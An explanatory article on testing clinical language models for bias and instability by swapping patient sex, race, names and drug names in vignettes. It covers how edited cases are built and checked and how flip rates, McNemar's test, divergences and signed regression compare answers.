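# Testing clinical language models by changing patient demographics, drug names and wording

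## What these tests are and why accuracy is not enough

A clinical language model takes in medical text, such as a doctor's note or a patient's message, and returns a label, an answer or advice. One way to test such a model is to edit a short written case, called a vignette, in a way that should not affect the patient's care, and then compare the model's answers to the two versions. These controlled edits, also called perturbations, typically change the patient's sex or race, replace a drug's name with another name for the same drug, or reword the text. If changing "he" to "she" changes the advice about a broken wrist, the patient's sex has affected the answer when it should not have.

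The tests apply to two kinds of system. A classifier reads a note and assigns one label from a fixed list, such as whether the patient is likely to return to hospital within a month. Most classifiers also output a probability, so a tester can measure a small shift even when the label doesn't change. A generative model writes text, such as answers to exam questions, draft replies to patients or triage advice (how urgently a patient needs care). The tester first has to find the decision in that text, which can be difficult. In *Medmarks*, a comparison of 61 models on medical tasks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that even OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when prompted for a concise answer. In their early experiments, models lost credit for correct answers because of formatting errors like this.

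Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sense and Sensitivity* that patients increasingly take medical questions to chatbots. Clinicians also use chatbots for tasks from paperwork to diagnosis, through public products such as ChatGPT and through software inside hospital record systems. Having a doctor check the output gives only partial protection. In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) had six oncologists answer patients' messages, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The edited replies stayed close to the drafts, with no significant difference in the kinds of content they contained. The oncologists more often told the patient to come in or promised some other direct action when they wrote unaided. So if a draft changes with the patient's sex or spelling, some of that change will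 probably reach the patient.

### One case in four versions

A test vignette might read: "A 58-year-old man has had burning pain high in his abdomen for three weeks. He takes ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. Since this morning his stools have been black and sticky. How soon does he need to be seen?" Black, sticky stools in someone who takes ibuprofen daily suggest bleeding in the stomach, so the right answer is emergency care today.

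| Version | Change to the text | What a sound model does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Sends the patient to emergency care today |
| Sex swapped | "man", "he" and "his" become "woman", "she" and "her" | Gives the same urgency |
| Drug renamed | "ibuprofen" becomes "Advil", a trade name for it | Gives the same urgency and still connects the drug with the bleeding |
| Misleading sentence added | "His neighbour says stomach trouble like this is usually stress." | Gives the same urgency, whatever it says about the neighbour |

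The original and the sex-swapped version form a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one case that differ only in the attribute under test. All three edits set up an invariance test, in which the correct answer stays the same after the edit. If $f(x)$ is the model's decision on the original text $x$, and $x'$ is the edited text, the model passes when $f(x') = f(x)$, even if the wording around the decision differs.

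In a directional test, the correct answer should change in a known way. Deleting the sentence about the stools should lower the urgency. Adding that the man fainted on his way to the bathroom must raise it or leave it unchanged. Directional tests are needed because a model that sends everyone to the emergency department, even patients with sore knees, would pass every row of the table.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the case. If the patient had been 28 with lower abdominal pain, the sex swap would have raised the possibility of pregnancy, and a different answer might well have been right. Rewording can also change the meaning. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, lists clearly harmless edits, such as "five mg" for "5 mg", but also substitutes "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which replaces the act of listening to the chest with the instrument. An error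 on that sentence is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

### Accuracy, stability and fairness

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches an answer key. Stability is how consistently the model keeps its answer after an edit that should not matter. Testers usually report its opposite, the flip rate, which is the share of cases where the answer differs between the two versions. Fairness has many definitions, but in these tests it means that the answer does not depend on patient characteristics that have no medical bearing on the case.

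Accuracy on exam questions has risen so much that it no longer separates the strongest models well. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) published a set of US medical licensing questions in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, and the best method they tried got 36.7% right. The models in *Medmarks*, many of them small, averaged 78.4% on the same set. Warner and colleagues describe an older test suite, made up mainly of medical recall questions, as mostly saturated.

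Models with high scores can still vary considerably when they retake the same test. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice tests three times, shuffling the order of the answer options in two of the runs. On one small set of questions, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 percentage points. When they repeated the test with the options in a fixed order, the gap shrank to 2 points, so most of the variation came from the shuffling and not from the randomness in how these models generate text. For GPT-5.1, the gap shrank from 5 points to 3, which is much weaker evidence of an order effect.

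In triage tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the majority verdict of three physicians 91.7% of the time on unedited cases, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Its agreement fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient's description was more emotional and colloquial. MedGemma-27B, a model built for medical use, had the lowest starting score of the five models, but its score never fell by more than 3.6 points. Choosing between the two on accuracy alone would therefore favor GPT-4o, even though the change in tone affected it more.

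Comparing a model's accuracy before and after an edit misses some of the instability that comparing its answers case by case would reveal. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 90 right both times. It may have given the same answers both times, or it may have changed 20 of them, 10 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right.

Stability guarantees very little about quality. A useless model that gives the same answer to every question is still perfectly stable and, in the sense used here, perfectly fair.

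A model can also treat patients unfairly when its accuracy looks flawless. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 vignettes in matched pairs. Within each pair, the header describing the patient changed and the clinical text below it stayed identical. Half the vignettes described textbook anorexia nervosa, and the ten model configurations they tested diagnosed it in nearly all of them, whoever the patient was. The other half described the symptoms vaguely. In those, the odds of a diagnosis of major depression were 6.09 times as high for Black patients as for White patients with the same symptoms. Accuracy on the clear cases did not reveal this difference, and accuracy is a poor measure on the vague cases because the researchers wrote them to allow more than one diagnosis.

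Even when a model is equally accurate across groups, its errors can be more dangerous for one of them. For example, a triage model could be right for 90% of men and 90% of women, but all its errors with women could be under-triage (too little urgency) and all its errors with men over-triage (too much). The women would then face most of the danger.

### Where the method comes from

Software engineers have long had to test programs without knowing the correct output in advance. They do this with metamorphic testing, which checks a relation that must hold between two outputs. For example, a program that computes sines must return the same value for 30 degrees and 150 degrees, and a tester can check this without knowing the value. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language software in a method and tool named CheckList, and introduced the terms "invariance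 test" and "directional expectation test". As *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, such a test checks only whether the original and edited outputs stand in the right relation, not whether either is correct. It therefore needs no answer key, which is useful in medicine because producing one takes physicians' time.

Their own examples came from commercial software that rates whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed the rating from Google's product in 20.8% of tests. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made its rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of tests. The products date from 2019, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the design of the tests has hardly changed since.

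The fairness side has a more formal ancestor. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a prediction as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different group. Write $\hat{Y}_{g}$ for the prediction a person would get as a member of group $g$. For someone who in fact belongs to group $a$ and has the record $x$, the predictor is counterfactually fair if

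$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{g} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other group $g$. The record $x$ is everything known about the person apart from the protected attribute, such as race. The definition uses probabilities because nobody observes all the background factors that shape a person's record, and so nobody can say for certain what it would have been in another group.

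Counterfactual fairness requires more than swapping a word. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without ever looking at race. To detect this unfairness, one has to imagine the customer with a different race and the car they would then have had. An edited vignette changes "man" to "woman" but leaves the history, the past treatment and the doctor's phrasing as they were. Strictly, matched pairs of such vignettes measure only the direct effect of the demographic words, although McCalla and colleagues present theirs as a way of putting counterfactual fairness into practice. A model could pass this test and still disadvantage women because of how doctors write about them.

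Researchers ran the same kind of experiment on doctors decades ago. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) filmed eight actors describing chest pain. The actors were Black or white, male or female, and aged 55 or 70, but they shared scripts, wore identical gowns and made identical hand motions. The researchers also varied the patients' risk levels and test results, which produced 144 versions of the case. Each of 720 physicians saw one version and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The odds of referral for Black patients were 0.60 times those for white patients, and the odds for women were also 0.60 times those for men.

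Newspapers reported this as "40% less likely", which was wrong. Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care* recounts how Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch checked the raw rates. Physicians had referred 90.6% each of white men, white women and Black men, and 78.8% of Black women. Averaged over both sexes, the rate for Black patients was about 84.7%, which is 7% lower than 90.6%. The odds are the number of patients referred divided by the number not referred, about 5.5 for Black patients and 9.6 for white patients, and the ratio of those odds is close to 0.6. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio can make a modest gap look much larger than it is. The same caution applies to the 6.09 reported by McCalla and colleagues, which their abstract describes as "over 6 times more likely".

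The reanalysis also showed that most of the gap came from the referral rate for one actress, who played the older Black woman. Because the study used only one actor for each combination of race, sex and age, it cannot separate a reaction to the group from a reaction to that person.

Later studies of doctors have had mixed results. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, covers one experiment in which the patient's race and sex made no significant difference to how 321 psychiatrists diagnosed major depression, and another in which advice on contraception from 524 health care providers varied with the patient's race and income. In *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*, surgeons named a heart attack in 56% of responses to a male case and 32% of responses to a female one, though nearly 80% of the participants were women,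 which is far from representative of the profession. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, clinicians assessed a white man and a Black woman with similar accuracy but chose the recommended emergency referral in 22% of responses for the man and 14% for the woman. This difference between assessment and treatment resembles the one found in models.

Testing language models avoids one limitation of the human experiments. Each of Schulman's physicians saw only one version of the script, because a doctor who saw it twice would guess the purpose. The study could therefore compare groups of doctors but could not show whether an individual doctor would change an answer. A tester can give a model both versions in separate sessions, so that the model has no memory of the first when it answers the second, and can repeat this over thousands of cases.

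### Where the cases come from

Most of the test cases come from a handful of collections. Jin and colleagues' MedQA contains 12,723 English-language questions from US licensing exams and mock tests, many of them full patient vignettes with four answer options. *MedMCQA* (2022) has about 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams in 21 subjects. r/AskDocs is a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers with verified credentials reply. Later tests reuse the 195 exchanges that Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took from it for *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). OncQA, which Chen and colleagues released with their study of oncologists, contains 100 invented cancer patients, each with a message to the clinic, drafted by GPT-4 and revised by an oncologist. MIMIC is a database of de-identified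 records from a Boston hospital, including free-text notes that many researchers use to train and test clinical classifiers.

The source of the cases affects what a test can measure. Exam questions come with an answer key, but they are public, so they may appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Forum posts and patient messages are closer to what a chatbot receives in use, but they have no key, so Gourabathina and colleagues had to create one from three independent physician readings of each unedited case. MIMIC records what happened to each patient afterwards, which gives a classifier outcomes to predict, but those outcomes depended partly on how the hospital treated the patient.

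## How an edited case is made and checked

The tester first chooses an attribute to change, such as the patient's sex, and then must find every place where the text reveals it. In the ibuprofen case above, those places are "man", "he" and "his". Other texts are harder to search. Gourabathina and colleagues worked with forum posts in which patients describe themselves in shorthand such as "28F" (a 28-year-old female), and with cancer records that have a separate line for gender. If the tester misses a mention, the edited case describes a woman with "his" sore knee, and the model's answer may change only because the text is inconsistent.

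Some gendered words should stay unchanged because they don't refer to the patient. Suppose the note adds that the man's mother had a heart attack at 60. Doctors usually count that as early heart disease in the family, because the common cut-off is 65 for female relatives and 55 for male ones. Changing "mother" to "father" when swapping the patient's sex would therefore remove a risk factor. Gourabathina and colleagues' instructions for sex swaps included exchanging "mother" and "father", so their set may contain errors of this kind.

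### Replacing, adding and rewriting

A program can use a word list to replace each listed term with its partner, such as "man" with "woman" or, in the RABBITS dataset of drug-name swaps, a brand name with a generic one. Everything else stays the same, and anyone can repeat the edit exactly. But some English pronouns have more than one partner. "Her" becomes "his" in "her knee" and "him" in "the doctor examined her", and a word list alone isn't enough to choose between them.

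Many cases don't mention the patient's race or income, so the tester has to add such details. *DiversityMedQA* (Rawat, Moon and colleagues, 2024) added a sentence such as "The patient is of African descent" before exam questions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) appended one line at a time to 352 records of children's emergency visits, for example that the patient was uninsured or needed an interpreter. It compared each answer with the model's answer to the original record, so a change could come from the added fact or from the presence of an extra line. Comparing "uninsured" directly with "commercially insured" would isolate the effect of the fact because both versions would have an added line, as they do with McCalla and colleagues' matched headers.

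A line added to a case also stands out. Aljohani and colleagues' prompt told the models to ignore race, insurance and similar facts, so their test partly measures how well a model follows that instruction. Some of the added lines, such as one mentioning a hospital stay in the past 30 days for a related complaint, could reasonably make a triage nurse more cautious. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that not every shift in their results should be read as bias.

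Another language model can make the edit instead. Gourabathina and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of swaps and a worked example, and told it to keep all other medical content exactly as written. A language model can handle "28F" and the two meanings of "her", but it may also make changes it wasn't told to make.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, gave the rewriting models much more freedom. They first removed race, sex and income from each exam case. One model then wrote a description of the patient's background intended to provoke bias, and another added it to the case. A third model, GPT-4o mini, answered the result. If its answer showed no bias, the description was revised, up to twice. These edits are adversarial, meaning they are chosen because they make a model fail, and they produce much larger effects than simple swaps. GPT-4o's accuracy gap between white and Black patients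 was 4.23 percentage points on an older set that changed only the attribute itself, and 18.73 points on AMQA. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that their set is better at exposing bias. But a description of someone's background adds more information than a one-word change, and some of it may bear on the diagnosis.

### Names, pronouns and labels

"Black woman", "Lakisha Washington" and "she" are different edits. The label states race and sex. The name only suggests them, and may also suggest the patient's age, social class or country of origin. The pronoun indicates sex but not race.

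Developers train models to be careful about race and sex, and stating a patient's race and sex explicitly might trigger that caution where a name would not. A tester can check this by running both versions, as Young and Matthews did in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). In one condition the patient line read "a 38-year-old Black woman", and in the other it gave only a name and an age. They also used 50 pain cases written by a clinician. The sentences in those cases needed pronouns, so "he" or "she" revealed the patient's sex even in the name condition, and only race depended on the name alone.

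Researchers can use a name to test a model for racial bias only if the model associates that name with a race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) checked this by asking three models to guess the user's race from prompts that signaled a Black user in different ways. The models could answer Black, White or unknown.

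| Signal in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B guesses Black | GPT-5.2 guesses Black |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation by a Black user | under 2% | under 2% |

The third model, OLMo 2 7B, recognized the explicit label 65.1% of the time and guessed White for nearly everything else. So when a test based on names finds no difference between groups, the model may be treating them equally, or it may not have associated the names with different groups. The guesses are an imperfect guide because a model may be influenced by an association that it doesn't report when asked. OLMo never guessed Black from dialect, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than those of the other two models. It may have been reacting to the grammar rather than to race.

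Tonneau and colleagues then compared how each signal changed the models' advice on health, pay and legal questions. For a given signal, the changes for Black and White users were almost identical across prompts, with a correlation of about 0.98. For the same group under different types of signal, the correlation was only about 0.66. How the prompt conveyed race mattered more than which race it conveyed. In 32.4% of the combinations they examined, a tester who used just one signal would have found a Black–White difference in the opposite direction from the majority of signals. That is a strong reason to use more than one signal, though only a third of their tasks concerned health.

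Changing one patient detail at a time shows which one a model responds to. Suppose the advice changes when "Keisha, a 59-year-old female" becomes "Jamal, a 59-year-old male". The tester can keep "Keisha" and change only the sex, then keep "female" and change only the name. If neither edit alone changes the advice, the model is reacting to the combination. Young and Matthews (2026) ran gender-only and name-only versions in *EQUITRIAGE*, with first names drawn from pools based on US Census and Social Security records.

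Each group also needs several names, because an effect found with only one could come from that particular name, as it could from the single actress in Schulman's study. The pain study used two names per group for some cases and ten for others. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) points out that people don't always perceive a distinctive name as the researcher intends, and what a name signals varies between cultures and over time. Young and Matthews took their Black and white names from a well-known study of job applications, but they chose the Hispanic and Asian names themselves without checking how people perceive them.

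### Crossing several attributes

In a factorial design, the tester writes a version for every combination of the attributes, so four races and two sexes make eight patients. For their six shorter cases, Young and Matthews asked each model about all eight patients five times, for 240 answers per model with explicit labels. Two names for each patient added another 480. They compared each answer with the one for a white man in the same case. Where the system allowed it, they used the same random seed (the number that sets a model's random choices) for both answers, which removes some of the chance variation from the comparison.

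The advantage of crossing attributes is that it can reveal an effect that exists only in combination. Schulman's study of chest pain is a good example. Write $r$ for the percentage of patients referred, with subscripts for Black or white ($B$, $W$) and female or male ($F$, $M$). The interaction is the racial gap among women minus the racial gap among men:

$$(r_{BF}-r_{WF})-(r_{BM}-r_{WM}) = (78.8-90.6)-(90.6-90.6) = -11.8$$

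The whole gap of 11.8 percentage points appears among the women. If Schulman's team had varied race only among men, or sex only among white patients, they would have found no gap.

The drawback is that each added attribute multiplies the number of versions. Adding three levels of income to the eight patients would make 24 versions of every case, and each extra comparison is another chance to find a difference by luck. More versions also don't make up for having few cases. Young and Matthews calculate that with only six cases, no comparison could remain significant after their correction for multiple testing if the case is the unit of analysis, so they rely on the 50 clinician-written cases.

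### Removing cases where the attribute matters

The tester has to remove cases in which the attribute could change the right answer before making the swap, or at least before counting the results. One method is to search for words that suggest the attribute matters. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded a case from their gender edits if it contained any term from a long list covering pregnancy, sex organs, hormones and related topics. This left 166 of 195 forum posts and 59 of 100 cancer cases.

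Their list includes "ultrasound", "thyroid" and "period", so it also rejects cases where a sex swap would be harmless. One of the sample edits that Rawat and colleagues published is about a 68-year-old with flank pain and a swollen kidney duct. A sex swap seems reasonable here, but the filter would reject the case because the patient had an ultrasound. The list also misses cases it should catch. For example, a hemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per deciliter is normal for a woman and slightly low for a man, but a note can report it without using any listed word.

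Rawat and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer to each question might depend on the patient's sex or ethnicity. Of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set, this excluded 602 from the sex test and 608 from the ethnicity test. Further cleaning by hand left 540 questions for sex and 567 for ethnicity. The team included no medical professionals and acknowledges that some unsuitable questions may remain. One published sample refers to a face "similar to that seen in the image A", but the image is unavailable to a text-only model.

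Xiao and colleagues filtered a MedQA set of the same size with written rules and GPT-4o. They rejected questions that had no patient, needed an image, or had a diagnosis that the attribute being changed might affect. They kept 801 as suitable for changing race, sex and income. Rawat's team, which filtered with GPT-4, had kept only 671 for changing sex. The matching source and number strongly suggest that both teams started from the same questions. If they did, GPT-4 had judged that at least 130 of the questions Xiao's team kept depend on the patient's sex, so at least one of the two filters was wrong about each of those.

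A language model used as the filter can remove the questions that would expose its own errors. If GPT-4 has wrongly learned that a disease hardly ever affects women, it will mark questions about that disease as dependent on sex, and the filter will remove them. Rawat and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4 on the remaining questions, so their results may make those models look fairer than they are.

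Relevance also depends on the question. One of Young and Matthews's six cases is a painful sickle cell crisis. Sickle cell disease is far more common in Black people, so race would matter if the question were about the diagnosis. Once the diagnosis is known, race has no bearing on how much pain relief the patient needs.

### Reviewing the edited cases

A file-comparison program can confirm that an edit changed only what it was supposed to change. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) used one on intensive care notes that had been edited one item at a time, such as age, sex or heart rate. The team then checked the notes by hand. They found no errors in the demographic details, which came from the hospital's database. About 5% of the vital signs, which a language model had extracted from free text, were wrong, and the team corrected them.

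The comparison program cannot detect whether the edited note still makes sense. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues made a sex-swapped version of each of their 1,001 randomly selected notes, apparently without removing any for medical reasons. If a man's note mentioned his prostate, the edited note described a woman with a prostate, and the program would not have flagged the error.

Finding that kind of error requires medical knowledge. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a paper on matching patients to clinical trials, a clinician saw the original chart beside the edited one, with the changes highlighted. An edit passed only if it achieved its purpose, gave no new reason to exclude the patient from the trial, and left the chart clinically coherent. The clinician also wrote a one-line reason for each decision, which lets others check the judgment.

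Review by people is slow, and its results depend on the reviewers. Xiao and colleagues used four reviewers, two of them with medical training, who corrected fewer than 100 of 4,806 edited cases. This low number could mean that the edits were good or that the reviewers were lenient. Reviewers with different backgrounds can also disagree widely. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked people to look for bias in a medical model's answers. On one mixed set, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and health equity experts in 22.0%. On another group of datasets, the rates were close, at 14.1% and 12.6%. These reviewers judged answers, not edits, but there is little reason to expect more agreement about edits.

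Physicians can also answer the edited cases themselves. Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the edit. They note that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that the two texts are medically equivalent.

Automated judges are language models that grade edits or answers, and they are cheap enough to check all of them. But a judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the edit or answer, so someone still has to compare a sample of its grades with a clinician's.

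### A test suite that went wrong

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) left out most of these precautions in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*. They drew 150 questions at random from the MedQA test set and made six versions of each, adding a short description of a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman at the start. Six models answered the original questions and every edited version. The answer to the edited version differed from the answer to the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

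Many of the edited cases made no sense. The program was supposed to reuse the patient's age if the question began with one, and otherwise to write "45-year-old", even if the patient was a newborn. Sometimes it failed to reuse an age that was there. After editing, one question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision opened with a 45-year-old white man who "presents with" her. MedGemma 27B changed its answer for four of the six versions of this question, possibly because it was unclear who the patient was. The patient's age also matters here, because multiple sclerosis, a likely cause of such symptoms in a 25-year-old woman, usually begins in early adulthood.

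Other questions didn't involve a patient. For example, the program put "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before a question about the statistics of a research study. No patient description could affect the right answer, and none changed the model's answer in that example. Questions like this lower the rate, while contradictory patient descriptions probably raise it, so it isn't clear whether the 20.3% is too high or too low.

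Purkayastha and colleagues do not describe removing unsuitable questions from their set of 150. Xiao's team rejected 37% of its own questions. At that rate, about 55 of the 150 would have been unsuitable, some because the patient's sex or race could legitimately change the answer.

Even with perfect edits, the 20.3% would not measure a difference between groups, because each comparison is between a version with a description and the original without one. A model that switched from A to B for all six descriptions would have a 100% rate of change, even though it treated all six patients identically. Looking for bias would require comparing the six versions with each other.

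Chance also contributes. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. If a model picks one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs of the identical question will disagree with probability

$$1-(0.9^2+0.1^2)=0.18$$

That is 18% without any edit. The records include ten repeated runs of each question, which could have shown how much the answers varied without an edit, but the paper doesn't compare the 20.3% with that variation. It also doesn't compare the edits with harmless rewording, which *Compared to What?* (2026) argues is necessary before attributing changed answers to the edited attribute. The pattern across models fits ordinary uncertainty quite well, since the most accurate model, MedGemma 27B (87.1%), changed its answers least and the least accurate, OpenBioLLM 8B (55.0%), changed them most.

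The figures are also inconsistent. All six models made the same number of comparisons, so their individual rates should average 20.3%, but the rates in the paper's summary table average 36%. Each of those rates corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 150, so the table may show rates per question instead of per comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Only GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, was used to check the models' explanations for stereotypes. It raised 3,128 flags, 1,932 of them in a category called "Other", and no clinician checked any of the flags. In the double vision case, it flagged the answer for the white man on the grounds that suggesting a tumor might reflect a stereotype that men are more prone to serious conditions.

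Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the test a stress test and warn against reading the results as the effect of race or sex alone. But Young and Matthews cite the 20.3% in their pain study without repeating the warning or mentioning the faulty descriptions. The figure appears in their survey of audits that they describe as "largely concordant in finding bias".

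## How changed answers are counted and compared with harmless rewording

A rate such as the 20.3% in Purkayastha and colleagues' study depends on how the tester counts changed answers, and its meaning depends on what the tester compares it with. The common measures can give very different impressions of the same answers, so it helps to try them all on one small set of cases.

### A worked example

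Suppose a tester asks a model "Does this patient need to be seen today?" about each of ten patients, then swaps each patient's sex and asks again. The table shows invented values for the probability the model assigns to "yes" each time. The model answers "yes" if that probability is above 50%.

| Case | Original patient | Right answer | "Yes", original | "Yes", sex swapped | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
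| 1 | Man | Yes | 95% | 85% | Yes both times |
| 2 | Man | Yes | 60% | 45% | Yes, then no |
| 3 | Man | No | 55% | 40% | Yes, then no |
| 4 | Man | No | 20% | 15% | No both times |
| 5 | Man | No | 10% | 10% | No both times |
| 6 | Woman | Yes | 80% | 90% | Yes both times |
| 7 | Woman | Yes | 40% | 55% | No, then yes |
| 8 | Woman | No | 45% | 55% | No, then yes |
| 9 | Woman | No | 5% | 10% | No both times |
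| 10 | Woman | Yes | 75% | 90% | Yes both times |

If $a_i$ is the answer to the original version of case $i$ and $a_i'$ is the answer to the edited version, then over $N$ cases

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases where } a_i \neq a_i'}{N} = \frac{4}{10} = 40\%$$

The net change in accuracy is the accuracy after the edit minus the accuracy before it. Here it is zero, because the model gets eight cases right before the edit and eight after. Cases 2 and 8 go from right to wrong, while cases 3 and 7 go from wrong to right.

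In the table, the model is less likely to recommend that women be seen, but neither number shows this. In all four flips, the answer is "yes" for the male version and "no" for the female version. The flip rate would still be 40% if two of the four had favored women. It also excludes case 1, where the swap cuts the model's confidence from 95% to 85% without changing the answer.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean one way. Let $b$ be the number of cases where only the male version gets "yes", and $c$ the number where only the female version does. If sex has no effect, each flip is as likely to fall one way as the other. The test statistic is

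$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(4-0)^2}{4+0} = 4$$

The usual chi-squared table gives a p-value of 0.046 for this result. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there is no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. But the table is an approximation that needs about 25 flips. With four, the exact calculation is the same as for four coin tosses that all land the same way, $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$, so four flips can never reach significance in the exact test. The tester also has to sort the flips by sex, because sorting them by original and edited version splits them two and two and makes the statistic zero.

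Other measures use the probabilities themselves. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, $Q$, is from another, $P$. For case 1, with logarithms to base 2,

$$KL(P\|Q)=\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)} = 0.95\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.85}+0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.15}\approx 0.073$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.101, so the result depends on which version comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing each version with the average of the two, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

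$$JSD(P\|Q)=\tfrac12 KL(P\|M)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\|M)\approx 0.021$$

This divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap, and the tester averages it over all cases. Both divergences detect the shift in case 1 that the flip rate misses, but they don't show which group the shift favors.

Mutual information measures how well the original answers predict the edited ones. Write $p_{ab}$ for the share of cases with answer $a$ before the edit and $b$ after it, and $p_a$ and $q_b$ for how common each answer is before and after. Three of the ten cases get "yes" twice, three get "no" twice, and two flip in each direction, so

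$$MI=\sum_{a,b}p_{ab}\log_2\frac{p_{ab}}{p_a q_b}=2(0.3)\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.25}+2(0.2)\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.25}\approx 0.029$$

Higher values are supposed to mean more stable answers. The highest possible score is at most 1 and depends on how evenly the answers are split. A model that answers "yes" in 99% of cases can't score above about 0.08 even if it never flips, and a model that always answers "yes" scores zero.

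A signed regression gives the direction. Let $d_i$ be $+1$ when the edit turns a man into a woman and $-1$ when it turns a woman into a man, and let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the probability of "yes". The tester fits

$$\Delta_i=\beta d_i+\varepsilon_i, \qquad \hat\beta=\frac1N\sum_i d_i\Delta_i=-0.10$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the change that sex doesn't explain. Describing the patient as a woman lowers the probability of "yes" by 10 percentage points on average. Without the signs, the average change would be only +1 point, because the two kinds of swap nearly cancel. The regression gives a p-value of about 0.0002 on the same ten cases where McNemar's test gives 0.125, because it uses the size of every shift and not only the four that crossed 50%. Researchers often run it on the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can keep rising or falling when a probability is already close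 to 100% or 0%.

### Answers that change without an edit

Some answers change between runs of the same prompt. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in a clinical agent, a program in which a model makes a series of decisions about one patient. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. For their main model, 8.7% of the comparisons differed. The rate was 2.2% for whether to move the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, a decision the prompt didn't define. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its rate.

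Bellibatlu and colleagues call this rate the instability floor, and they show exactly how it enters a flip rate. Suppose the model says "yes" to the original version with probability $p$ and to the edited version with probability $q$. If the tester draws one answer to each, the probability that they differ is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac12\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]+(p-q)^2$$

The expected flip rate is the average of the two versions' floors plus the square of the change in the probability of "yes". A version's floor is how often two runs of it give different answers. If a sex swap raises the chance of "yes" from 60% to 70%, the floors are 48% and 42%, which average 45%, and the expected flip rate is 46%. The ten-point effect adds only one point to the flip rate. A tester who measured only the original's floor of 48% would find a flip rate below it and might wrongly conclude that the swap did nothing.

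A flip rate at or below the floor isn't evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running both versions repeatedly, reporting the floor separately for each decision, and using McNemar's test to check whether the flips lean in one direction. That test can still miss effects that favor women in some cases and men in others.

The tester also has to measure the floor and the flip rate in the same way. In their pain study, Young and Matthews gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the same prompt with different random seeds, and its decision about strong opioids changed in 17.9% of pairs. When they changed the patient's stated race or sex but kept the seed, the decision changed in 5.7% of pairs. This rate was lower because keeping the seed removed most of the randomness. When the seed also differed, the decision changed in 19.3% of pairs, close to the 17.9% floor.

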